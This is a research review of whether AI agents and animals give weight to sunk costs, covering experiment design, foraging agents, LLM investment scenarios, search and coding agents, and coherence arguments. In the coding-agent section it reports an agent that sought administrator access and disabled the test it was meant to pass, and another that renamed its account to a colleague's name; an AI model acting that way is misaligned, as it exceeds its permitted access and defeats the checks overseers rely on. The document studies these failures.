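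The main result should be the difference between quitting rates early and late in a run, at a fixed payoff. If the payoff for stopping is 3 and the agent quits 40 of 100 runs after 5 steps but only 25 of 100 after 25 steps, the effect is 15 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval would be about 2 to 28 points with 100 runs in each group, and about 11 to 19 with 1,000.

The experimenter should also repeat the test with an edited record. A language model's only record of its past work is usually the text in front of it, so the experimenter can insert work it never did. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) does this with failed searches, and includes neutral records for comparison. Neutral records are important because length alone may change a model's behavior. Routine work would be better than failed searches, since each failure is also evidence that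 the approach won't work. If real work has an effect but the edited record does not, the experimenter should check whether the record left out something the agent wrote while working.

Some versions of the test should attribute the same work to another agent or to the user. If the agent persists only when the work is its own, it may be imitating the way people justify their own decisions. But *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) shows that an agent should sometimes keep a plan it would not choose afresh, because changing it disrupts people who rely on it. Suppose a new plan is worth 3 more than a repaired one but changes eight actions instead of two. If each change sets others back by 1, the new plan sets them back by 6 more, so the agent should repair the old plan. The instructions should therefore make clear that nobody relies on the current plan.

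Starting points that look the same to an observer may not give the agent the same prospects. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from agents' internal activity in the first round, when visible behavior predicted it barely better than chance. An experimenter should therefore have the agent continue many times from each starting point and check that it succeeds equally often from each. Cursor's training system can already copy a complete coding environment partway through a run, which would make this practical.

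The agent must also be able to stop. Kim and colleagues found that about 96 percent of a small model's runs reached the turn limit under one software setup, often because the model never produced the required final action. An experimenter could easily mistake this failure for persistence. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) provides separate actions for finishing and for asking a human for help, and distinguishes both from runs that end because the budget runs out.

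Before testing whether past work affects quitting, the experimenter should check that the agent quits more often when its chance of success falls or the payoff for stopping rises. An agent that ignores its prospects could quit equally often after 5 and 25 steps, so equal rates alone would not show that it is forward-looking. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), telling agents about costs or limits changed when they stopped but did not make them base the decision on the evidence they had found.

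The experimenter should test copies of the agent trained with constant, rising and capped penalties. If, after a long run, the copy trained with capped penalties persists more and the copy trained with rising penalties persists less, the agents are probably applying the penalties they learned in training. If all the copies persist more after more work, the penalties cannot explain it, and human text or the choice of training runs is a more likely cause.

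## What trained AI agents have been found to do

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only how much work an AI agent has already done, though one study of search agents comes close. Other studies have found agents that stay too long, fund failing projects or ignore signs that a plan isn't working, but agents can do all of this without giving any weight to past effort or spending.

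### Agents trained by trial and error

Most agents in deep reinforcement learning train in episodes, such as repeated attempts at a maze. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Courage to Stop* that these agents show the sunk cost fallacy because they continue each episode to its end, even after entering a part of the maze they have already learned is unrewarding.

But the standard agents Liu and colleagues tested had no way to end an episode. Liu and colleagues compare them to someone who watches a bad movie to the end because of the price of the ticket, but the comparison is inexact because that person is free to leave.

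The LEAST method adds a rule for quitting an episode and starting a new one. At each step, the agent predicts how much reward is still to come and compares this with the median of its predictions at the same step of recent episodes. It quits if the prediction falls below a threshold based on that median, and the threshold is lower when the agent still has a lot to learn. For example, if the median is 50 and the agent now predicts 40, it would normally quit. But if it is adjusting its predictions twice as strongly as usual, which suggests that the situation is unfamiliar, the threshold falls to 25 and it continues.

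In longer mazes, a standard agent scored around 60 out of 100, while an agent with a rule for abandoning poor attempts did almost as well as in short mazes. Abandoning a poor attempt helps because it leaves the agent more steps for better ones. The result doesn't show that the standard agent gave any weight to steps it had already taken. To test that, the researchers would have to give the agent a quit action and see whether it quit less often after taking a longer route to the same spot.

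Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 12 agents to move between two patches in a simulated 3D world. The reward at a patch fell by about 1 percent with each step the agent stayed, and the patch refilled once the agent reached the other one. The agents chose when to leave and, like starlings and rats, stayed longer when the patches were farther apart, by nearly 10 steps for each extra meter.

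The agents also stayed in each patch 15.8 steps longer on average than the marginal value theorem recommends. The theorem counts all rewards equally, but Wispinski and colleagues had trained the agents to value later rewards less. An agent that discounts by 1 percent per step values a reward 58 steps away, about the length of an average journey between patches, at 56 percent of its full value, so it has a reason to stay where it is. When the researchers allowed for each agent's discounting, the average difference fell to 0.9 steps and was no longer significant.

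The distance stayed the same throughout, as in Kacelnik's field test with starlings, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the last journey from the effect of the next one. Still, the agents did almost exactly what their training rewarded, so a sunk-cost bias could explain little of their behavior.

*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compared three learning algorithms on a similar task in two dimensions. DreamerV2, which learns a model of the world to predict the results of its actions, stayed for about the recommended time, usually a little longer. PPO, which has no such model, stayed far too long, and R2D2 failed to learn the task.

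PPO stayed longest when the patches were closest together. A bias toward recovering the cost of the journey should have had the opposite effect.

Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict the future drives efficient foraging. Their evidence is limited because they did not tune any of the algorithms or adjust the theorem for discounting. Wispinski and colleagues trained agents that had no model of the world, yet these agents came close to the best leaving time once discounting was taken into account.

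### Language models as executives

Experiments on language models mostly use written scenarios, as does much of the research on people. For *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), Barkett, Long and Kröger ran 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini. They began by adapting an experiment by the organizational researcher Barry Staw, in which people put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

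In the new version, a company had already spent $10 million on one of its two divisions. In half the trials o4-mini had made that choice, and in the other half a predecessor had. The model then divided another $20 million between the divisions. On average, it gave the division that had received the first investment these amounts:

| Who made the first investment | After poor results | After good results |
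|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model cut funding to failing divisions, and cut it slightly more when it had chosen those divisions itself. This is the opposite of the human result. But when the model made the first choice, the researchers had also told it that its job depended on sound judgment, which could have made it more cautious.

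The company had spent the same $10 million in every trial, so the experiment tests the effect of responsibility, not of the amount spent. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' rule, two agents with the same λ would give the $10 million the same weight, regardless of who chose to spend it. Testing the effect of the amount would require some trials with no first investment or a much smaller one.

Barkett and colleagues also had o4-mini advise a vice president on a similar investment. In 500 trials, it never supported a plan to put more money into a failing division. The other results are hard to interpret because the researchers describe the same percentages as support for the vice president's plan in one place and as support for further investment in another.

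The results changed when two agents discussed the decision. After three rounds of messages, pairs of equal rank chose the failing division in 99.2 percent of trials. When one agent decided and the other only advised, the figure was 46.2 percent.

Both kinds of pair had made the same earlier investment with the same poor results, so past spending alone cannot explain the difference between them. Something about reaching a joint decision must have mattered. The data may also contain an error. The paper gives the average share of money that went to one of the divisions as 46.2 percent for unequal pairs and 99.2 percent for equal pairs, exactly matching the two rates above. Those averages would give an overall share of about 73 percent, but the paper reports 48.7 percent.

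In the last experiment, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was now declining while another was growing. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay, and owned stock options tied to the declining division. When asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the declining division 68.95 percent on average.

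The stock options gave the executive a personal reason to support the division, whatever the company had already spent on it, so what looks like a strong tendency to keep funding a failing project may not be a response to sunk costs. The researchers also asked the model to think as a leader facing sunk costs, which may have suggested the behavior they were looking for. They had no comparison group and tested the result against an even split. A better comparison would be an executive with the same stock options and family pressures who had just joined the company.

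### Do models continue failing projects?

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* describes a more direct test of the effect of past investment. The open model gpt-oss-120B decided whether to continue projects with poor prospects, and the researcher compared its answers with and without a sentence about earlier spending. Adding such a sentence changes people's answers by about 35 percentage points.

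The test had 12 versions. Some named the psychological effect, some replaced the textbook story with an invented one, and some gave the model an agreeable or skeptical personality. In nine versions, the sentence about earlier spending made no difference. The largest difference in the other three was 1.9 points, in the opposite direction from the human effect.

In a test of conformity, this model never followed a group's obviously wrong answer unless the prompt named the famous experiment, in which case it followed the group 83.3 percent of the time. The model could therefore reproduce a well-known human result when prompted, but it did not do so for sunk costs.

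The sunk-cost stories may have made quitting too easy, however, because they described continuing as having poor prospects and quitting as more cost-effective. Suppose a company has spent $9 million and would lose another $5 million by continuing. An agent with λ = 1/3 would count quitting as a $3 million loss, so it would still quit. The test could therefore miss a moderate sunk-cost bias. It would be more sensitive if continuing were only slightly worse than quitting.

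*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* cites work by Pagliaro that also found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models, but their main results do not isolate sunk-cost effects because they combine questions about sunk costs with questions about three other biases.

*Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (2024) contains an apparent counterexample, in which Meta's Llama 3.1 chose to stay at a casino table where it had been losing. Its stated reasons were that it had already invested $500 in chips and that other tables might be worse. The second reason concerns the future, and the example does not show which reason affected the choice.

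A model's explanation may also not show why it chose something. In another answer, Llama 3.1 calculated that a gamble was worth $100 on average, but its stated reason for preferring the gamble was that this average was more than a guaranteed $100. To find out whether the $500 mattered, an experimenter would have to change only that amount.

### Values learned from past rewards

Language models can also learn what options are worth from a record of earlier results. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), models chose between imaginary slot machines to win as much money as possible. The eight machines came in four pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After 20 rounds with these pairs, the models chose between machines from different pairs, with the earlier results still available to them.

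GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose the machine that paid $18, which had been the better one in its pair, over the machine that paid $21, which had been the worse one in its pair. The starlings in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment showed a similar preference when choosing between two symbols with the same delay.

The bias depended on how Hayes and colleagues presented the results. When the record stated how much more or less each machine had paid than the other in its pair, both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B showed a strong bias. With this record, Llama-2-70B chose a $33 machine over an $18 machine in only 6 of 30 runs. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked the models to estimate each machine's average payoff before choosing.

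*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), a larger study by the same researchers, tested four models on five tasks. The models favored options that had been better than their alternatives in two tasks when the record was plain, and in four when it included comparisons. In one task, a perfect player would have chosen such options 62.5 percent of the time, but the models chose them 72.1 percent of the time with the plain record and 92.6 percent with the comparisons.

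Hayes and colleagues could describe this behavior well with a simple learning rule:

value of a reward = (1 − ω) × overall score + ω × local score

The overall score runs from 0 for the smallest reward seen so far to 1 for the largest. The local score does the same for the rewards in a single round, and ω (omega) sets how much the local score counts. With payoffs from $15 to $36, a reward of $18 next to one of $15 has an overall score of 0.14 and a local score of 1. A reward of $21 next to one of $24 has an overall score of 0.29 and a local score of 0. If ω is one half, the $18 and $21 rewards have values of 0.57 and 0.14, so the agent prefers the machine that pays less. This happens whenever ω is above one eighth.

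The models' behavior is history-dependent valuation, not sunk-cost sensitivity, because they paid nothing to play any machine and had no course of action to abandon. The experiments support Kacelnik and colleagues' general point that the circumstances of learning affect later choices. They do not support their explanation for it, because they did not vary effort or need.

These results may not fully apply to current models. The researchers tested models from 2023 and early 2024 and told them to answer without explaining their reasoning. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and may estimate average payoffs without being asked. That could weaken the bias, as it did in the older models.

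### Search agents with a record of wasted work

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* reports the experiment that comes closest to isolating past work. The researchers asked models questions about invented people and organizations, such as who founded a particular company. Each model had to search a small collection of documents, in which one trail led to the answer and another led nowhere.

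Before a model began, the researchers inserted 10 searches along the useless trail into its record, as though it had already made them. In comparison runs, they inserted an equally long record of searches through unrelated documents. In both cases, the model could then make 12 more searches or document requests. The researchers checked whether any search it made returned mostly documents from the useful trail.

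Eight of the nine models switched to the useful trail less often after the wasted searches than after the unrelated ones. The difference was 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next, which switched 87 percent of the time after the unrelated searches and 23.5 percent after the wasted ones. The difference ranged from 3.6 to 17.4 points for seven others, and MiniMax M2.5 showed none.

This is good evidence that the content of a record can keep an agent pursuing an unproductive search, beyond any effect of the record's length. It is weaker evidence of sunk-cost sensitivity, because the wasted searches, unlike the unrelated ones, gave the model names and leads to follow up. The researchers also ended the record of wasted searches by asking the model to continue its investigation where it had left off. A model that followed this instruction would resume the unproductive search however much effort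 the earlier searches had taken.

Qwen3-Next switched much less often after only two wasted searches, while the other models' switching fell slightly or not at all as the number rose to ten. If the amount of work already done affected the models' choices, we would expect ten searches to reduce switching a good deal more than two. For Qwen3-Next, a brief hint about where to look seems to have been enough to reduce switching.

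An experiment could separate these explanations by giving models the same information from the useless trail in either two searches or ten, and adding unrelated text to make the records equally long. If models switched less often after ten searches, the information could not be the reason.

It also made no detectable difference whether the researchers described the wasted searches as the model's own work or as a previous assistant's. A model that imitated human self-justification should have switched less after its own work, but Qwen3-Next, if anything, switched less after the previous assistant's.

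In a further test, the researchers arranged for the first results to point down the useless trail, so the models made the wasted searches themselves. Models that later got to search freely usually switched. But many runs ended before that point, and they may have differed from the runs that continued. The same selection problem complicates the experiments with waiting mice.

### Coding agents that stop too late or too early

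*Knowing When to Stop* measures persistence in more realistic work. Its researchers gave eight models software to repair, then interfered with the computer environment in ways the agents could not always fix. One Gemini 3.5 Flash agent had to edit files only an administrator could change. By its fifth step, it had enough evidence that it needed help. It went on to seek administrator access and disable the test it was supposed to pass, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

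In runs where only outside help could solve the problem, agents had enough evidence of this after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34 percent continued to the 80-step limit. They could have stopped at any time and reported that they had not verified a repair.

The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. Agents now made 17.5 calls after they had enough evidence, and only 6.7 percent reached the limit. They still took about 7.5 steps to gather that evidence, so they had done the same amount of work by the time they should have stopped. Past effort therefore cannot explain why agents without the tool persisted so much longer.

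The tool and instructions probably mattered because they made clear that the agent could stop without finishing. This would fit with training that rewards only finished tasks, but the experiment did not vary the models' training.

Models also differed widely. Two versions of GPT-5.6 never reached the step limit, even without the tool. For Kimi K2.5, adding the tool reduced the share of runs that reached the limit by 73.3 percentage points.

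Some agents stopped too early instead. In one set of tests, the environment failed twice and then recovered. With the new tool available, there were ten runs in which the agent asked for help before trying again, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. An agent can therefore give up too early on one problem and too late on another, depending on which ways of stopping it has.

Over-persistence alone does not show a sunk-cost bias, because an agent might be equally reluctant to quit at every stage. Suppose two agents have reached a point where they should stop, after either 10 or 50 wasted steps:

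| Agent | Quits after 10 steps | Quits after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 100 runs | 5 of 100 runs |
| B | 20 of 100 runs | 5 of 100 runs |

An agent that persists too often does not necessarily become less likely to quit as it does more work. Even one that does might be responding to something else, such as a smaller remaining budget. *Knowing When to Stop* does not compare how likely agents are to quit after different amounts of work. Researchers could do this by introducing the same fault after either 5 or 40 steps and leaving the same number of steps afterwards.

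### Evidence that agents do not use

An agent may also persist because it wrongly believes that its plan is working. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. If it believed that Alex had received the message, it could have kept waiting without giving any weight to the turns it had already waited.

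Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway.

Some agents noticed they were repeating themselves without making progress and changed their plans. But they often changed only their next action and kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so it returned. Such a belief can make an agent persist even if λ is zero.

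A language model did the classification behind these figures, and the researchers have not yet checked how often people would agree with it. The researchers also looked only at failed runs, so we don't know how often agents ignore similar evidence in runs that succeed.

The mistakes typically began less than a fifth of the way through a run. This fits with *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), which describes agents that settle on one interpretation of a task near the start and follow it to the end. The paper proposes detecting this by running the same task several times and comparing the model's internal activity at the same step of each run. If the activity is very similar across runs, the model may have settled on an interpretation before it finished gathering evidence.

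Early commitment and sunk-cost sensitivity predict different behavior later in a run. An agent that settles on an interpretation after three steps may resist changing its plan as much at step 10 as at step 50. If it keeps its plan because of the work it has already done, it should resist less at step 10, when it has done less.

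## Does strong selection produce forward-looking agents?

Developers keep training agents harder and on more tasks, so today's agents may be a poor guide to later ones. According to a well-known argument, strong selection or training removes wasteful choices, and an agent that wastes nothing acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. If it values only what happens from now on, it will ignore sunk costs. Animals look like a counterexample. After hundreds of millions of years of selection, starlings still prefer one food source to another because they were hungrier when they learned about it.

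### From less waste to expected utility

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives an example of waste that selection or training might remove. A software assistant agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week for evening-only access, which is less than the original $5 membership provided.

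Grace writes that such waste could disappear if the assistant notices the problem and revises its own preferences, if its developers correct it, or if more consistent assistants outcompete it. Dawkins and Carlisle relied on competition when they argued that parents swayed by past investment would leave fewer descendants.

Grace thinks these pressures are real but does not claim to know how strong they are. They have not made people consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. Grace adds that this may be a poor guide to machines, since computers have quickly done things that took evolution far longer. Grace also says inconsistency may sometimes have helped our ancestors, as hypocrisy can help a social animal.

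In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub discusses the more radical claim that more intelligent things behave less coherently. A reader objected that AI systems come about very differently from humans and animals. The objection is fair, but if animals are a poor guide to AI, we also cannot cite natural selection's success in removing waste as evidence that training will remove it.

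### What selection leaves in place

Selection acts on a rule's overall results, not on each choice. In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) point out that several rules may do well in the environment where they evolved, yet perform very differently in a new one such as a laboratory. They illustrate this with the matching law, under which an animal divides its responses between two options in proportion to the rewards each has brought. In some experiments, a different division would bring more reward.

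Even a rule that does slightly worse in the wild can last a long time. If a bias reduces an animal's surviving offspring by 1 percent, the ratio of animals with the bias to animals without it will halve in about 69 generations. If the bias matters so rarely that the reduction is only 0.001 percent, halving will take about 69,000 generations. In a population of 10,000 breeding animals, chance would outweigh an effect that small, and the bias might even spread.

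A bias can also last because it comes with something useful. If learning more from meals eaten when hungry gives an animal 0.5 percent more offspring, and the bad choices this sometimes causes reduce its offspring by 0.1 percent, selection will favor the learning and the bias together unless a mutation separates them. Attention, memory and planning also use biological resources, and *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012) argues that this limits how intelligent selection will make an animal.

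The same paper explains why behavior that is irrational for an individual may not be irrational for the population. Suppose birds breed once and then die. Valley nests produce three young in dry years and none in wet years, while hill nests do the reverse. Three years in four are dry, so a bird maximizes its expected offspring by choosing the valley. But a lineage that always chooses the valley will die out in the first wet year. A lineage whose members each choose the valley with probability three quarters will multiply by about 1.71 a year in the long run. This example concerns risks that all the birds share, not sunk costs, but it shows that selection does not always favor individuals that maximize their own expected offspring.

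Other choices look inconsistent even though they are the individual's best option. Expected utility theory requires transitivity, meaning that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows that an animal's best strategy can break this rule. An option it doesn't choose now may still protect it from a run of bad luck later. For example, an animal with a reliable source of poor food nearby can risk relying on a richer but less predictable one. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston) reports similar violations in an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain.

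Findings like these weaken the animal counterexample too, because the apparent biases may not be biases. Forward-looking animals could also behave like the starlings that stayed longer after long flights, the sunfish that defended more fiercely after more fanning, and the mice that seemed reluctant to quit after long waits.

The best remaining case is the preference for food that an animal learned about when hungry, but nobody has measured how much this preference harms animals in the wild. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (2025), which studies a different bias, argues that natural selection does not operate under principles of coherence, but leaves open whether such biases occur in wild populations and how much they affect fitness. The animal evidence therefore shows that a history-dependent rule can survive long selection, but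 not that it can do so when it greatly reduces fitness.

### Does persistence help an agent learn?

A sunk-cost bias might persist partly because it aids learning. The essayist Gwern argues in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that people may stick with a project because they would learn less by switching. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and at the end of each of the first nine there is a 20 percent chance that another project wrongly looks better. Someone who switches whenever this happens will finish only 13 percent of the projects they start, and will rarely find out whether their forecasts were right.

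This is a good reason to persist, but it concerns the future. If finishing a project would lose 1 but teach a lesson worth 2 in later projects, a forward-looking agent should finish it.

What an agent would learn by continuing is also usually the same however much it has already spent. The economist Richard Thaler described people who would drive through a snowstorm to a game if they had bought tickets, but would stay home if the tickets had been free. Paying for the tickets would not make them learn more from the game. Past spending matters only if it indicates how much there is still to learn or how soon the result will come.

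An early draft of Gwern's essay supported the argument with evidence that young people, who know less and so have more to gain from information, are more prone to the bias than old people. But the young children in Arkes and Ayton's review, who had the most to learn, seemed less prone to it than adults. A general habit of persistence might still help an agent that cannot work out what information is worth, but that does not explain why the habit should grow stronger with the amount spent.

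### Outcomes and histories

The argument from selection also has a logical gap, because whether a choice is wasteful depends on what the agent values. Suppose an agent can reach the same fork by a short or a long route, and can then finish a task or quit for another prize. It finishes after the long route and quits after the short one. If it values only the final outcome, finishing is optimal only if it is worth at least as much as quitting, and quitting is optimal only if finishing is worth no more, so both choices can be optimal only if the two outcomes are worth the same.

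*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) generalizes this reasoning. It assumes that the agent can see the current state, that the result of each action is certain, and that only the final state has value. If an agent's choices conflict in this way across all the final states, directly or through a chain of comparisons, the agent can be optimal only if all final states have equal value. The simplest example is an agent that could move to any state at every step but always stays put.

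A version of the result also holds for nearly optimal agents. They can make conflicting choices between two outcomes only if those outcomes have nearly equal value. A sunk-cost bias could therefore survive strong training when continuing is only slightly worse than quitting.

The conflict disappears if the agent also values how it reached an outcome. Suppose finishing is worth 10 and quitting 12, but finishing after the long route earns a bonus of 3. The agent then finishes after the long route, because 13 is more than 12, and quits after the short route, because 10 is less than 12. Its choices maximize a utility defined over whole histories, but a utility defined only over final outcomes could fit them only if finishing and quitting were worth the same.

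In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this freedom to argue that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's behavior from coherence alone. In Grace's version of the argument, even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives it 1 point for doing whatever it does. Wentworth and Lorell accept that any behavior is optimal if we can choose the rewards for earlier steps freely, but they consider coherence informative once we specify what the utility is about. An agent sensitive to sunk costs is therefore incoherent as a maximizer of future outcomes, but may be coherent under another description.

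It can also be reasonable for an agent to care about histories. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever and can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back. The agent values staying on the low path at 100, the middle path at 0 and the high path at 50, and also assigns values to walks that change paths. None of these values looks irrational, but no fixed rewards for being on the three paths can reproduce them all.

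Whether a bird's choices conflict also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If the long route leaves the bird exhausted, finishing exhausted and finishing fresh are different final states, so its choices after the two routes don't conflict, even if it cares only about the future.

Grace objects to Shah's argument on the grounds that an agent is not coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function to fit its behavior. The agent's actual preferences matter, and if they conflict, it may have a reason to change. Take the gambler at Kleinberg and colleagues' slot machine. We could explain why the gambler plays a second round by supposing that he or she dislikes quitting after a loss, but someone who consistently gave weight to that dislike would have refused the first round. Earlier choices can therefore help show whether a utility function over histories describes the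 agent's preferences or only fits its last choice.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) questions whether an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid waste. The best-known theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, states that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. One condition, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.

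Suppose someone cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete. They might then choose the album over the egg and a dollar, and later swap the album for the egg alone, ending up without the dollar they could have had.

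Thornley's remedy is a rule that the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so it keeps the album. An agent that had never been offered the dollar could accept the same swap without breaking the rule. The rule makes choices depend on history, but only on which options the agent refused, not on how much money or effort it spent, and it prevents waste.

Shah replied by proving that an agent cannot have circular preferences if it names a price for every swap and nobody can drain its money by leading it through a circle of swaps. Thornley agreed but answered that having no circular preferences falls short of expected utility maximization. The proof also assumes complete preferences, as Shah acknowledged, because an agent that can name a price for every swap already has them. Avoiding waste therefore does not, by itself, make an agent an expected utility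 maximizer or stop its past from affecting its choices.

### How training differs from evolution

Training usually gives much denser feedback than natural selection, which acts on inherited rules through the surviving offspring an animal leaves after a lifetime of choices. Suppose quitting at the right time raises an agent's average score by 1 point, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require about 1,600 runs with well-timed quitting and 1,600 without. Developers can run these in parallel, and some training methods also give feedback at every step. This favors forward-looking agents if the reward includes the cost of continuing and gives credit for stopping. If quitting always counts as failure, denser feedback will only make the agent learn sooner to persist too long.

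What an agent can observe may matter more than how much feedback it gets. A chess program that receives only the current position cannot be influenced by pieces it gave up earlier. A language-model agent usually receives a record of its whole run, so its past work can influence every decision. Removing the record would often make the agent worse, because it cannot see whether a software fault is fixable and has to judge from what it has tried. Wentworth and Lorell note that their proof fails when an agent is uncertain about its current state. Under such uncertainty, we should expect a forward-looking agent's decisions to depend partly on its history.

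Training can't select between rules that always lead to the same action during training, even with dense feedback and a full record. Suppose one agent continues when its chance of success is above 60 percent, and another continues whenever it has taken more than ten steps. If every training run that lasts more than ten steps has a chance of success above 60 percent, both agents will make the same choices after step ten, however long training continues. On a long, hopeless task, the first will quit and the second will continue. Houston and colleagues describe the same problem for animals in a laboratory.

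Developers can add long, hopeless tasks to training and see whether the agent learns to quit, whereas evolution needs many generations to respond to a new environment. But people also give agents new kinds of work much faster than most animals' environments change, and may let them run longer than they did in training. An agent trained on runs of up to 50 steps has had no feedback about what to do at step 300.

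Language models can also reason explicitly about sunk costs, which a starling presumably cannot. An agent could compare the estimated value of continuing with that of stopping and ignore what it has already spent. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, a different history-dependent bias disappeared when the researchers asked models to estimate average payoffs before choosing. But in some of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent acknowledged evidence against its plan and continued anyway. Reasoning during a run also doesn't change the agent's trained parameters, so a bias it overcomes in one decision may return in the next if it doesn't repeat the comparison.
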